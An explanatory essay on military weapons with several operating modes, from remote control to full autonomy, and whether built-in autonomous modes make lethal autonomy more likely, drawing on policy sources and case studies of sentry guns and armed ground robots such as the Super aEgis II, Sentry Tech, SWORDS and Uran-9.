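# Do military robots with several operating modes make lethal autonomy easier to reach?

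## Weapon modes and what "lethal autonomy" means

A multi-mode weapon can operate under more than one level of human control. Many armed robots, gun turrets, missiles and drones are multi-mode weapons. An operator may steer such a weapon by remote control or let it pick out and attack targets by itself, and switching between these modes sometimes takes no more than a new setting or a software change. This raises the question of whether building in the autonomous mode makes militaries more likely to let machines choose and attack targets.

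An imagined example shows how the modes differ. A tracked robot the size of a small car guards a road near a front line. It carries a machine gun, a daytime camera, a thermal camera and a laser rangefinder, and a radio links it to an operator in a shelter three kilometres back. A pickup truck with a gun on its bed and four people aboard drives up the road.

In *remote-controlled mode*, a person at a distance chooses each target and fires. The operator drives the robot, spots the truck on the video, decides that it is hostile, aims and pulls the trigger. The robot steadies the gun and carries out commands. Delay on the link matters a good deal. Robert Testa, a US Army weapons engineer quoted in Mobility Engineering's *Killer Robots*, wanted at most 250 milliseconds between the camera and the operator's screen. At ten rounds a second, a gun fires two or three in that time.

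In *semi-autonomous mode*, the machine may find, track or steer to a target, but a person chooses the target. For example, software scans the video, detects a truck and draws a box around it on the operator's screen. The operator then accepts or rejects the truck as a target. If the operator accepts, the gun can follow the truck on its own, and either the operator or the software may time the shot and fire.

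In *supervised autonomous mode*, the machine selects and attacks targets while a person watches and can stop it. For example, an operator switches the mode on and marks out a stretch of road. The software compares a truck on that road with a stored description of hostile vehicles, registers a match and opens fire. The gun can still fire if the operator falls asleep, whereas in semi-autonomous mode it cannot.

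In *fully autonomous mode*, once activated, the machine selects and attacks targets with no further human action. It may have the same gun, cameras and software that an operator was supervising an hour earlier, but now nobody is watching or nobody has a working link. If the machine attacks a truck, people made their last decisions before the truck appeared, and those decisions were general: which road, which hours and what type of vehicle.

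Much of the literature describes the same differences by a person's place in a decision "loop". A person is "in the loop" when the weapon can attack only targets that person has chosen, as in remote-controlled and semi-autonomous modes. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* equates "on the loop" with human supervision and "out of the loop" with full autonomy. The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), the directive that made several of these definitions official, counts supervised weapons as autonomous because they can select and engage targets without further input, even though a person can override them.

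*Lethal autonomy* means that a machine selects and attacks targets where people may be killed. It can therefore occur with a supervisor on the loop or with no supervisor. Whether autonomy is lethal depends on the targets and their surroundings. A gun that automatically shoots down shells over empty sea is autonomous but puts few people at risk, whereas the same gun is lethally autonomous when it fires automatically at crewed aircraft.

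### Autonomy belongs to functions

An armed ground robot may have to drive, search, track, choose a target and fire. Engineers can automate any one of these functions and leave the rest to a person. The robot could drive itself along a road, for example, while an operator does all the shooting. In some tanks, the crew drives and navigates while an automatic protection system detects incoming rockets and fires at them. Readers therefore learn little from the word "autonomous" unless they also know which of the machine's functions run without a person.

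Lethal autonomy depends on who or what chooses the target and applies force to it. Under the definition in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2025), a position paper of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), autonomous navigation does not by itself make a weapon autonomous. Sophisticated software is not the test either, since a landmine with almost no computing applies force in response to whatever sets it off, while a robot with an excellent self-driving system may still rely on a human gunner. In a 2024 submission to the United Nations, the United States argued against definitions based on "levels" of autonomy because technical criteria go out of date, whereas one can always ask whether people are relying on the machine to select and engage targets. The four modes are therefore best read as descriptions of who or what is choosing targets and firing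 at a given time.

An *embedded weapon* is a weapon built into a robot, so that one machine senses, moves, aims and fires. Other designs divide these functions among machines. For example, a drone spots a truck, a computer elsewhere selects it as a target, and a launcher fires. Article 36 (2025), a group that campaigns on weapons law, warned against draft treaty language that could imply that all the functions must be in one physical unit. Lethal autonomy does not require an embedded weapon, but embedding lets one machine's software control every function needed for an attack.

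### Choosing a target and locking on to one

Suppose the operator marks the truck and launches a small missile at it. Two hundred metres from the truck, the radio link fails and the operator loses control, but software in the missile keeps the truck in view and steers into it. This is *terminal guidance*, in which software steers a weapon over the last stretch to a target a person has already picked.

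Now suppose the operator launches the missile towards a valley with an instruction to find and destroy armed trucks. The final seconds may look the same from outside, but the operator has chosen only a category, and the machine finds the particular truck it will hit. The legal scholar Aurel Sari (2026), in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems*, focuses on this division of labour because people always do some of the selecting, even with a fully autonomous weapon. They decide what kinds of object are fair targets, write the profile that the sensor data must match and set how close the match has to be.

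The difference affects what a person can check before launch. In the Lieber Institute's *Target Selection by Machines* (2026), Sari splits the verification of a target into four tasks: gathering information, judging how reliable it is, deciding whether the law permits an attack on that kind of object, and confirming that the object about to be struck is the one in question. A person who picks a particular truck can finish all four before launch. A person who picks a category can establish beforehand that mobile rocket launchers are lawful targets, but only the machine is in a position to determine whether the shape in front of its sensor is a launcher or, in Sari's example, an ice-cream van.

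The boundary between semi-autonomous and autonomous weapons is less clear when a person selects a group of targets. The Department of Defense still treats a weapon as semi-autonomous if an operator has selected a "specific target group", such as a particular formation of enemy tanks, but not if the operator has selected only a model of tank. The chair of the United Nations expert group on lethal autonomous weapons made nearly the same distinction at the session that opened on 31 August 2026, between a formation that the attackers have identified and a class within which the system determines what to attack. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (July 2026) describes a hypothetical case in which drones are sent to attack a tank formation that scouts saw twenty minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered to find cover.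 If the drones then hunt for single tanks in the area, it is unclear whether they are still attacking what a person selected.

Some homing missiles raise a similar difficulty because they lock on only after launch, to whatever their seeker detects. The Department of Defense counts them as semi-autonomous if crews follow procedures that maximize the chance that the seeker will have only the chosen target in view when it switches on. The mode then depends on the crew's care in aiming rather than on the hardware.

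A person can also make the choice with little judgment because of *automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. An operator who approves every box the software draws is still formally running the robot in semi-autonomous mode.

### How a weapon changes mode

The simplest route is an operator's switch. In the imagined robot, it might be a menu on the control screen, which a tired operator could misread. This is presumably why the US directive calls for interfaces that show which actions the person must perform and which the system will perform, with clear procedures for turning functions on and off.

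A commander may instead fix the mode before the mission by loading a file that sets the area, the hours, the permitted targets and whether the operator's menu includes the autonomous modes. Sari describes a real example in the SPICE-250, an Israeli guided weapon whose users set a policy in advance on whether it may engage secondary targets.

A software update can add a mode to a weapon after it leaves the factory. Engineers call a system's current status its *operating state*, and they record which states can lead to which in a *state transition matrix*. For the robot with four modes, the matrix has four rows and four columns. The entry in row *i* and column *j* shows whether the robot can pass from mode *i* to mode *j*. Leaving out the diagonal, there are twelve possible changes. The designers might allow a move from remote-controlled to semi-autonomous mode at the press of a key and block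 every direct path from remote control to full autonomy. An update that adds a mode adds a row and a column. An update that unblocks an entry adds no mode, but it can give an operator access to an existing one. The US directive provides for further testing in both situations.

The last route is a lost radio link, which can change the robot's mode without anyone acting at the time. Terrain, distance or enemy jamming can cut the link, so designers have to decide in advance what the robot will then do. It could stop and hold fire, drive home, carry on against a target the operator had already chosen, or begin selecting targets itself. According to Just Security, earlier versions of the Switchblade 600 could carry on against a chosen target. The Switchblade is an American loitering munition, a flying weapon that circles an area until it finds or is given a target, then destroys itself in hitting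 it. If a robot is designed to begin selecting targets when the link fails, an enemy can change its mode by jamming the radio. Supervised autonomous mode is especially exposed to this because the supervisor can no longer intervene once the link is gone. Unless the software then ceases fire by itself, the robot is in fully autonomous mode without anyone having selected it.

### Barriers to lethal autonomy, and to force

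Several barriers can stand between a remote-controlled gun and lethal autonomy. The *technical barrier* is what engineers must build or change. It is easy to underrate because making a gun fire by itself is much easier than making it fire at the right things. Testa said some time after November 2013 that the army could "easily" enable its remote weapons to aim and engage on their own, but that the sensors and processors then available would give little or no assurance of what the guns had hit.

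The *approval barrier* is the need for permission, which may come from a law, a ministry's review before a weapon enters service, or rules of engagement for a single operation. The *use barrier* is whether a commander or operator chooses the autonomous mode. A unit with full permission may leave the mode off because its soldiers distrust it or fear for their own side's vehicles. Conversely, if the control screen offers the mode, an operator under attack can select it without permission, and the approval barrier then fails although no rule has changed.

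Just Security reports that some weapons can already operate fully autonomously, and that only doctrine and policy keep them in semi-autonomous use. The article's main example is the Altius, a drone made by the American company Anduril. Anduril has marketed the drone as having an operator "on the loop", but its chief executive said in 2023 that the operator still makes the final decision on whether to engage. For a weapon like this, the technical barrier to letting it attack on its own may be small, and nearly all the restraint comes from how it is approved and used.

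The barrier to using force is separate from all of these. Governments and commanders hold back from attacks partly because of the risk to their own soldiers, and a purely remote-controlled robot could weaken that restraint. A commander who would not send a squad into a defended building might send the robot, with a person still choosing every target and pulling the trigger. That would mean more force but no lethal autonomy. Conversely, an army already at war might switch its guns from semi-autonomous to fully autonomous mode and fight the same battles it would have fought anyway. Evidence that robots make attacks more frequent is therefore not evidence that they bring lethal autonomy closer.

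## The argument that a built-in autonomous mode lowers the barrier, and the replies

Critics of armed robots worry that by the time a government debates whether to permit lethal autonomy, its army may already own weapons that are capable of it. The technical barrier would then be gone, and only the approval and use barriers would remain. The argument has five steps:

1. The mode exists. An army that buys a weapon for remote control also gets software that can select and attack targets, or could add it cheaply.
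2. Switching costs little. Moving to the autonomous mode takes a setting, an update or a new order, whereas a new weapon takes years.
3. War creates pressure to switch. Enemies jam radio links, fighting outpaces human reactions, and armies have too few operators.
4. Each use makes the next seem normal. Soldiers and officials who have accepted autonomous fire in one situation find it easier to accept in a slightly different one.
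5. Outsiders cannot see the change. The weapon looks the same in every mode, so legislators, journalists and foreign governments may not know that there is anything to object to.

If all five steps hold, building an autonomous mode into an army's weapons makes the army more likely to let machines choose and attack targets. The steps come from different authors, most of whom were writing about autonomous weapons in general rather than weapons with several modes.

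### Who holds which step

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) states most clearly that the mode exists and is easy to switch on. In its position on autonomous weapons, the ICRC (2021) wrote that many remote-controlled weapons can already identify, track or select targets by themselves, and that "a software upgrade or even just a change of doctrine" would be enough to make them apply force autonomously too. A change of doctrine involves no engineering, since the army only tells its operators that they may use what the weapon can already do. The ICRC added that a malfunction or a hacker could have the same effect.

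Noel Sharkey, a British roboticist and a leading campaigner against autonomous weapons, worried about the reverse order, in which a robot is made autonomous first and armed later. *The evitability of autonomous robot warfare* (Sharkey, 2012) points out that an autonomous robot is not a weapon until someone arms it, so weapons law may not apply to it until late in its development. Sharkey feared that arming it would by then be a "relatively simple add-on". An article in Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine, likewise describes lethal autonomy as a set of features that engineers can add to many weapons, rather than a type of weapon.

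In *Slippery Slope* (2019), Frank Slijper of the Dutch peace organisation PAX looked for safeguards among fifty arms producers selected for a survey. Slijper rated thirty of them "high concern" and only four "best practice", and often found it unclear how companies would stop others from adapting their technology for lethal autonomy. The ratings are weak evidence of what the companies intended, because a company working on relevant technology could get the worst rating just by not giving a meaningful answer.

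Both sides of the debate over a ban largely agree that militaries will face pressure to switch robots to autonomous mode. The philosopher Robert Sparrow (2007) predicted "strong pressure" to let robots operate fully autonomously, because the reasons for building them are also reasons for letting them fire. The manager of Future Combat Systems, a US Army programme that was to include many robots, assured Sparrow that a person would approve every use of lethal force. Sparrow expected such rules to last only for the short to medium term, because once one country could field robots that did not need approval, its rivals would have a powerful incentive to do the same.

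Schmitt and Thurnher, two lawyers at the US Naval War College who opposed a ban, made much the same forecast in *Out of the Loop* (2013). They thought "operational realities" would probably lead the United States to stop keeping a person in the loop. They cited an estimate that a single Predator drone needed at least 55 people to operate it, and they expected enemies to get better at jamming links and to field faster machines. Brookings' *Applying arms control frameworks to autonomous weapons* adds that overworked drone pilots burn out.

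General John Murray, then head of US Army Futures Command, gave an example of the pressure from speed when he doubted that "any human can keep up with a drone swarm" (Defense One, 2021). But he was discussing defence against drones and limited the point to what he called non-lethal decisions. A commander can feel strong pressure to let machines shoot at other machines without feeling the same pressure where people may die.

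The idea that each use makes the next seem normal is mainly Sharkey's. In a 2008 article for the Scientists for Global Responsibility newsletter, Sharkey predicted that deployment would "happen piecemeal and leave us sleepwalking" into a moral minefield. The legal scholars Kenneth Anderson and Matthew Waxman, writing in 2012 for the Hoover Institution, also expected automation to increase gradually as advanced militaries found it increasingly attractive, but they opposed a ban. The ICRC warned in 2025 that the trend towards more types of target and more situations of use could erode the limits that militaries now observe.

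In *Losing Humanity* (2012), Human Rights Watch classed a weapon as fully autonomous even with a person on the loop, if that person's supervision was too limited to matter. By that standard, an army could gradually reach full autonomy without changing operating modes, just by giving each supervisor more to watch. As a remedy, Human Rights Watch (2025) again called for "meaningful human control over the use of force" at a United Nations consultation in May.

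The least disputed step is that the change is hard to see from outside, since a burnt-out truck looks the same whether a person or a program chose it as a target. Investigators can establish after the fact that an army used blinding lasers, as Communications of the ACM notes, but armies can easily mask their use of autonomous killing features.

### Embedded weapons and what the supervisor sees

Building the weapon into the robot may weaken oversight further. Suppose soldiers without a robot attack the pickup truck on the road. A scout sees it and radios a description, an officer checks whether friendly vehicles are nearby, and a gun crew aims and fires. Each handover gives someone a chance to ask what the truck is doing there. In the robot, software can pass the target from camera to gun in a fraction of a second. The only person left is the supervisor, whose only information about the truck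 comes from the robot's cameras and the label its software has put on the picture.

Sparrow described a similar problem in fighter aircraft. Researchers were developing systems that would turn radar and other data into moving icons, marked as friend or foe, that a pilot could read quickly. The pilot would still decide whether to fire, but would rely on the computer's identification.

People deciding quickly also tend to overlook what they have not been shown. In *Guidelines for the human control of weapons systems*, Sharkey (2018) gives the example of a man firing a rifle. He looks like a hostile fighter until someone sees that he is shooting a wolf that was hunting his goats. If the robot's camera zooms in on the man, the supervisor will not see the wolf. This is why Sharkey's conditions for meaningful control include full awareness of the target area, as well as time to think and a way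 to call off the attack.

In the embedded-weapon argument, the source of the supervisor's information matters more than the position of the gun. A supervisor who also has video from a separate drone can check what an embedded weapon reports. But a separate launcher adds little protection if its crew sees only a list of targets from the same software.

Combining a robot and a weapon can also remove a legal check that comes before any battle. The US military first approved the Predator drone for surveillance and later armed it with Hellfire missiles. According to Sharkey's *Killing Made Easy*, the Judge Advocate General's office decided that the armed Predator needed no separate legal review because the drone and the missile had each already passed one. Sharkey thought the same reasoning could let an army put an approved gun on an approved autonomous robot without further permission.

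### One operator and ten robots

Suppose one operator supervises ten robots, each robot presents a possible target every 60 seconds, and each check takes 10 seconds. The checks then require 100 seconds of work every minute, so one operator cannot do them all.

More generally, if *N* robots each present a target every *T* seconds and a check takes *c* seconds, the fraction of the operator's time that checking requires is

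*Nc / T* = (10 × 10) / 60 ≈ 1.67.

No operator can keep up when the value is above 1. If ten targets arrive each minute and an operator checking every one in order gets through six, forty will be waiting after ten minutes. The last in the queue will wait nearly seven minutes, and the truck will probably have gone by then.

The operator could skip four checks in every ten, or cut each check to six seconds and risk missing the wolf. The army could field only six robots, which would leave the operator with no time to spare, or hire a second operator. But armies want robots partly so that one soldier can direct many of them, and Sharkey points out in *Killing Made Easy* that one soldier cannot operate several by remote control. The remaining option is to let the robots make some of the decisions.

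In semi-autonomous mode, the robots hold fire on the four targets that nobody checks, so the army may miss some enemies. In supervised autonomous mode, they attack unless the operator objects, so the same overload leads to unchecked attacks. Sharkey's guidelines therefore reject control that gives the operator only a short time to veto. They also reject having the operator approve targets one at a time, because of automation bias, which several experiments have found. On Sharkey's view, then, much of the human control may be gone before anyone selects the autonomous mode.

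The result depends heavily on how often targets appear. On a quiet road, ten robots might present one target each per hour, and the operator would need less than two minutes an hour to check them all. The pressure to hand control to the software would come in bursts, during heavy fighting, when the operator also has the least time to notice the software's mistakes.

### The replies

The simplest reply is that an army can forbid its soldiers to use the autonomous mode. Schmitt and Thurnher make the related legal point that a rifle is a lawful weapon even though a soldier can use it unlawfully, for example to shoot a civilian. There is also evidence of restraint. The ICRC reported in 2025 that militaries generally use autonomous weapons only against military objects such as missiles, radars and warships, usually where no civilians are present, and that a person supervises almost all of these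 weapons.

This shows that having the mode does not inevitably lead to unrestricted use. Many of these weapons, though, defend ships, bases and vehicles against incoming missiles and rockets, so their record is weaker evidence about an armed robot in a town. Rules can also loosen once a capability exists. Schmitt and Thurnher themselves expected US policy to change as the technology improved. In a 2015 article, the physicist Mark Gubrud noted that some advocates of autonomous weapons were citing existing weapons as evidence that it was too late for a ban, though he thought those weapons were a reason to act sooner.

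Defenders answer the claim that switching is too easy by arguing that a commander can also switch back, for example by using the autonomous mode in an empty desert and returning to remote control at the edge of a village. Amoroso and Tamburrini (2019), who favour meaningful human control, propose "if-then" rules of roughly this kind, in which a weapon's mission, location and way of working determine the type of human control the law requires. A weapon with several modes could follow such rules as its surroundings changed, whereas one with only an autonomous mode could not be deployed.

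Schmitt and Thurnher argue that even a weapon that cannot tell a soldier from a civilian could lawfully attack a tank formation in a remote desert, but not vehicles on a road that carries both military and civilian traffic. Using such a weapon lawfully therefore depends on someone noticing when the setting has changed. Jamming may also make it impossible to return to remote control, leaving the robot stuck in autonomous mode.

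Another reply denies that switching to autonomous mode gives up human control. McFarland (2018), in a post on an ICRC blog that does not speak for the organisation, argues that autonomous control *is* human control, because people write the software that determines when the weapon attacks. On this view, the choice is between a person deciding live and a machine carrying out a decision process that people defined earlier. Schmitt and Thurnher similarly observe that no autonomous weapon is entirely free of humans, since people set its parameters and decide to use it in a particular place. Modern War Institute's *What is meaningful human control, anyway?* extends the point to designers and campaign planners, who can set limits long before an operator sees a target.

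The ICRC agrees that a person always decides to launch the weapon. But because the user does not choose the specific target, the ICRC (2026) says, commanders must assess in advance whether every possible strike would be lawful, throughout the area and for as long as the weapon is active. A commander might manage this for a robot that guards 200 metres of closed road for an hour, but for one that roams a district for a week, the commander would have to anticipate school buses, ambulances, surrendering soldiers and farmers with rifles. A reader of McFarland's post also objected that the programmers may not know what a machine that learns during use will do. McFarland answered that developers would have to restrict and test what it could learn, but admitted that some questions about this remained open.

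McFarland's reply is about whether lethal autonomy is acceptable, not whether it is easy to reach. Even if well-chosen limits amount to human control, the machine still finds the particular truck and fires at it. A commander who accepts McFarland's view also has less reason to leave the autonomous mode off.

The same is true of the reply that autonomy could reduce errors. The roboticist Ronald Arkin, quoted in Sharkey's 2012 article, was convinced that autonomous robots could "perform more ethically than human soldiers are capable of". Arkin was troubled by a survey of the conduct and attitudes of US troops in Iraq, and hoped that a robot, which feels no anger or desire for revenge, would follow the laws of war and the rules of engagement if programmers wrote them into its software. Arkin's design also included a number called "guilt", which would rise each time the robot broke its rules.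 Once the number passed a set threshold, the software would no longer permit lethal force.

Sharkey compared this to a thermostat that cuts off the heating. The software could apply its rules only if other systems, which did not yet exist, distinguished civilians from fighters. Machine vision has improved a great deal since 2012, so that objection is now somewhat weaker. Sharkey's other main objection, which depends less on sensors, is that deciding whether a military gain justifies expected civilian deaths takes human judgement, and there is no agreed way to measure either. In its 2021 paper, the ICRC objects to the comparison itself. It argues that people use both kinds of weapon, so the fair comparison is between people attacking targets they have chosen and people using weapons whose specific targets they have not chosen.

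Schmitt and Thurnher warn that a ban could lose a chance to reduce harm to civilians. Nobody can rule that out, particularly for tasks that tired or frightened soldiers do badly. But if militaries come to believe that autonomy would reduce this harm, they will have one more reason, and a good one, to switch to the autonomous mode. Someone could therefore agree with both Arkin and the critics, and conclude that built-in autonomous modes make lethal autonomy more likely and that this is sometimes good.

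Landmines are a partial counterexample to the claim that use leads to acceptance. Armies used these crude autonomous weapons in many conflicts, but many states banned anti-personnel mines in 1997 because of the harm they had already done to civilians, as Neil Davison of the ICRC recounts in *What you need to know about autonomous weapons*.

Records offer an answer to the problem of visibility. A military can log which mode a robot was in, and purchases, tests and orders leave paperwork before anyone fires. But outsiders benefit only if they can see these records, and checking modes under a treaty would be difficult.

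### When a slippery-slope argument is sound

People are right to dismiss a slippery-slope argument as a fallacy when nothing connects one step to the next. This argument has plausible connections, because jamming gives a commander a reason to switch to the autonomous mode, and a successful first use gives the staff a precedent. But every connection also has to be fairly strong, because each uncertain step makes the final outcome less likely.

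Suppose, for illustration, that an army with the built-in mode has an 80% chance of coming under serious pressure to use it. If it does, there is an 80% chance that it switches to it. If it switches, there is an 80% chance that the practice becomes routine, and if so, an 80% chance that it spreads to targets where people may be killed. The chance that all four steps happen is 0.8⁴, or about 41%, even though each step is likely.

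A sound argument must also compare this with what would have happened otherwise. If the same army had a 30% chance of reaching lethal autonomy without the built-in mode, perhaps by ordering a new weapon, then the mode adds only 11 percentage points. The quantity that matters is

P(lethal autonomy, given the built-in mode) − P(lethal autonomy, given no built-in mode).

It is hard to estimate how much a built-in autonomous mode lowers the barrier because armies do not acquire modes at random. An army that already wants lethal autonomy will look for weapons that offer it, so its later use of the mode may reflect that existing preference rather than the mode's availability. The most informative comparison would be between units with and without the mode that face similar jamming and staff shortages.

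Finally, the slippery-slope argument holds only if there is no good place to stop. John Canning, a US Navy engineer whose work Sharkey discusses in *Killing Made Easy*, proposed one, which was to "let machines target other machines" and leave people to target people. If armies could follow that rule, they might use autonomous modes for decades without much lethal autonomy. Sharkey doubted that they could, because a machine usually cannot hit a weapon, such as a tank, without also hitting the people using it. A missile in flight is an exception because nobody is aboard.

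### What the cases should show

If the argument is right, militaries are likely to use autonomous modes once they have them, especially under jamming, time pressure or a shortage of operators. It would be evidence against the argument if such a mode went unused throughout a hard war. A weapon that fires autonomously only because it has no other mode would not be evidence either way.

Switching modes would probably also require less approval than acquiring a new weapon. The armed Predator suggests how this could happen, although it gained missiles rather than autonomy. But if militaries put each new mode through the same tests and legal reviews as a new weapon, switching is not as easy as the argument requires, even if the software costs little.

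If a built-in autonomous mode lowers the barrier, the targets should widen over time, from missiles and radars to vehicles with crews and then individual people. As a baseline, the ICRC knew of no autonomous weapons apart from landmines in use against people in 2021. Davison has since described interest among militaries and weapon developers in targeting people directly. Interest is weaker evidence than use, but a clear move towards such use would suggest that militaries are not keeping to Canning's line between targeting machines and targeting people.

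If the argument is right, militaries should also seldom withdraw an autonomous mode after adopting it. An army may drop a mode because it worked badly, because the weapon became obsolete or because a rule required it, and only the last of these shows that the approval barrier can be rebuilt. Secrecy makes all four predictions harder to test. If outsiders cannot see which mode a weapon was in, a lack of reported autonomous attacks is weak evidence that none took place, and a manufacturer's advertisement for the mode does little to show that anyone used it.

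## Border sentry guns and armed ground robots

A sentry gun is a turret that monitors a stretch of ground and can aim, and sometimes fire, at whatever enters it. It is designed to target people, whereas most weapons that already fire automatically shoot at missiles and shells. *Mapping the development of autonomy in weapon systems* (2017), a survey by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), found only three models: South Korea's SGR-A1 and Super aEgis II, and Israel's Sentry Tech.

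### South Korea's SGR-A1 and Super aEgis II

Samsung Techwin, then part of the Samsung group, developed the SGR-A1 sentry gun with Korea University and completed it in 2006. It has a machine gun and an optional grenade launcher, and uses a low-light camera and pattern-recognition software to look for people. Another South Korean company, DODAAM, followed with the Super aEgis II in 2010. This is a 12.7 mm machine gun on a turret that turns full circle at 60 degrees a second, with a colour camera for daytime, a thermal camera and a laser rangefinder. DODAAM says it can detect and lock on to a person 3 km away by day and 2.2 km away at night.

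Detecting a person at that distance is much easier than working out who the person is. According to SIPRI, all three sentry guns recognise targets mainly by heat and movement, so they cannot tell a civilian from a soldier. The SGR-A1 can reportedly recognise arms raised in surrender, and the Super aEgis II can sense explosives under a person's outer clothing. DODAAM was also working on an update that would tell friend from foe by uniform. Even with these features, the guns could still mistake a farmer with lowered arms and no uniform for a soldier. Some lawyers thought this risk made automatic fire unlawful everywhere, while others would have allowed it where nobody could reasonably expect civilians, such as the Demilitarized Zone (DMZ) between the two Koreas.

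Accounts of the SGR-A1 conflict on whether it could fire alone. SIPRI describes a gun that could only alert an operator, who then took control, spoke to the intruder through the turret's audio equipment and decided whether to shoot. Each robot needed at least two people, an operator and a commander. Human Rights Watch also wrote that the robot could fire "if a human grants the command". But Korea Peace Now (2020), a campaign for a formal end to the Korean War, says "various sources" confirmed that the robot could also act autonomously, and The Firearm Blog reported that two experimental sentries could shoot without human intervention. In 2007 a Samsung engineer told the magazine IEEE Spectrum that a person should make the final decision to shoot, but according to the same article, the robot had an automatic mode.

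The blog also reported that Samsung Techwin had obtained a US patent for an "automatic shooting mechanism and robot". The patent is evidence that the company's engineers had worked on automatic fire, but not that any army bought a gun with that feature. The conflicting accounts may describe different versions of the gun, or one version with an automatic mode that the army kept switched off.

Stanford CIS's *The South Korean Sentry* concludes that outsiders cannot be sure whether the gun has an autonomous function. It says neither Samsung Techwin nor South Korea could have admitted to one, and suggests that one reason was the bad press about killer robots on the border. If that is right, public disapproval gave the army a reason to avoid the autonomous mode, but also a reason to hide it.

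Sources disagree about where the SGR-A1 was deployed. Korea Peace Now places it along the demilitarized zone. SIPRI reports that the army never fielded either gun in the zone, because the 1953 armistice bars weapons there, but that it tried the SGR-A1 in Afghanistan and Iraq. Both accounts of the border could be true if the gun stood just south of the zone. South Korea had retired the SGR-A1 by 2017, and there is no well-documented case of it firing at anyone, in any mode. It is not known who could have selected an automatic mode, or with whose permission.

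### Buyers who turned automatic fire off

The record of the Super aEgis II is clearer, mainly because the journalist Simon Parkin visited DODAAM for a July 2015 BBC Future article. Jungsuk Park, a senior research engineer there, told Parkin that the original version fired automatically. It could detect a person, speak a warning and shoot without anyone's approval. Customers asked for safeguards because they feared the gun might make a mistake.

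DODAAM responded by giving the gun three modes, which in SIPRI's description amount to semi-autonomous, supervised autonomous and fully autonomous. In the first, an operator must enter a password to unlock the gun and then give a manual input before it can shoot. DODAAM said every user at the time had chosen that mode. The reported buyers included Qatar and the United Arab Emirates, which used the gun to protect air bases and other important sites.

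The gun came from the factory able to fire by itself, and no treaty required the buyers to give that up. They asked for more human control anyway, for a weapon whose main targets were people. This is good evidence against the claim that militaries will use an autonomous mode once they have it.

The refusal is easy to reverse, though. DODAAM made firing require a password but kept both autonomous modes in the product, and SIPRI's account mentions nothing that would stop a buyer from selecting one later. A password may restrain a nervous soldier at the console, but not a commander who is entitled to change the settings. Each buyer's armed forces therefore decide what the approval and use barriers are. The claim that all users chose the first mode dates from 2015 and comes from the manufacturer, which had an interest in reassuring people.

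The buyers' stated reason was a worry about mistakes, which better software could reduce, and DODAAM was already working on software to recognise uniforms. Buyers who objected on principle to a machine killing people would have less reason to change their minds as the sensors improved.

Nor did these buyers have much need for the automatic mode. A person walking at 1.4 metres per second takes

3,000 / 1.4 ≈ 2,140 seconds,

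or about 36 minutes, to cover the 3 km at which the gun can detect someone by day. Even a runner at 5 metres per second would take ten minutes. An operator has time to look, give a warning, wait and look again. A fixed gun can also use a cable, which an enemy cannot jam. The buyers turned down autonomy where it offered them little, and their choice is weaker evidence about what an army would do during a large attack, with too few operators and a failing radio link.

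### Israel's turrets on the Gaza border

Israel has used its sentry guns against people for years. The state-owned company Rafael completed the Sentry Tech in 2007, and the Israeli army installed it along the Gaza border. The turret can acquire a target and keep the gun trained on it, but a person has to fire. According to the Wikipedia article *Sentry gun*, operators have shot dozens of people with it, and the first reported killing was apparently in December 2008, during an Israeli offensive in Gaza. Israeli sources said that the approval process was complex but could take less than two minutes. They also said that operators mainly fired warning shots, if they fired at all, because seeing the protective dome open often made people retreat.

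The army's early plans went further. In 2007 Barbara Opall-Rome reported in Defense News that the army wanted to link guns and sensors into automated "kill zones" about 1,500 metres deep, and eventually to run them without human intervention. An officer said that a person would have to stay in the loop at least at first. This is what critics of armed robots fear: that an army will start with human approval and drop it once commanders trust the machine. But ten years later SIPRI still described a gun that handed control to an operator when it detected somebody. Either commanders never came to trust the gun, or they had other reasons to keep the operator.

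During its attack on 7 October 2023, Hamas used drones to knock out communications towers and the remote-controlled guns along the border, The New York Times reported. A gun that began firing by itself when its link failed might have stopped some of the attackers if the drones had not destroyed it, but it would also have been firing in an area where Israeli soldiers and civilians were soon mixed up with the attackers. In the published accounts, the guns stopped working and none switched to automatic fire. The attack could still persuade other armies that a gun which depends on a distant operator has a serious weakness.

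Israel has widened its use of remote-controlled turrets without any known change in their operating mode. In 2022 the Associated Press reported that the army had set them up at sites in the West Bank, including the al-Aroub refugee camp, where they could fire tear gas, stun grenades and sponge-tipped bullets at protesters. On the Gaza border, a person approved the shot when the guns killed. Both cases may help show how distance affects a soldier's willingness to use force, but neither is a case of lethal autonomy. There is no public evidence that the army ever approved the automatic mode it had planned.

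### SWORDS and MAARS

Turrets are fixed in place, but mobile robots have to cross rough ground and usually depend on a radio link. The first ones the United States sent to war had trouble with much simpler things than choosing targets.

The US Army sent three SWORDS (Special Weapons Observation Reconnaissance Detection System) robots to Iraq in 2007. Each was a tracked bomb-disposal robot with a machine gun on top. SWORDS had no autonomous mode, so a soldier drove it, watched its video and fired its gun from up to about a kilometre away.

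The robot never fired in combat. In 2008 Popular Mechanics quoted Kevin Fahey, the army official in charge of the programme, as saying that the gun had started moving when it was not supposed to. The manufacturer, Foster-Miller, then said there had been three uncommanded movements, all before the robot's safety certification in 2006. A loose wire caused one and a broken solder joint another. In the third, a motor overheated and shut down during a long test on a slope, and the robot slid back down. The robots stayed in Iraq, but soldiers kept them in fixed positions behind sandbags, which removed most of the advantage of a mobile robot. Fahey warned that one bad accident could set armed robots back by ten or twenty years.

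Foster-Miller's successor robot, the Modular Advanced Armed Robotic System (MAARS), appeared in 2008 with a larger machine gun, the M240. Its control software let soldiers mark areas the robot was not to fire into, which made it harder for an operator to hit friendly troops. A person still chose each target, and the software could only prevent a shot. The Marine Corps was still experimenting with MAARS in 2016.

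These two robots don't show whether soldiers would use an autonomous mode if they had one. They do suggest that the barriers to approval and use can be high for any armed robot, since faults found in testing made officers cautious even about a gun that a soldier controlled throughout. An army worried about a loose wire in 2007 was very unlikely to let the same robot choose its own targets.

### The Uran-9 in Syria

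Russia's Uran-9 is much larger, a tracked vehicle of about 12 tonnes with a 30 mm cannon and anti-tank missiles. An operator in a separate vehicle controls it by radio. Russia tested it in Syria, and in June 2018 Andrei Anisimov, a researcher at a Russian defence ministry institute, described the results at a conference in St Petersburg.

Operators had lost control of the robot 17 times for up to a minute and twice for up to an hour and a half. The radio link's range fell from several kilometres to between 300 and 500 metres among low buildings. The cannon fired late six times and failed once, and the robot could not shoot accurately while moving.

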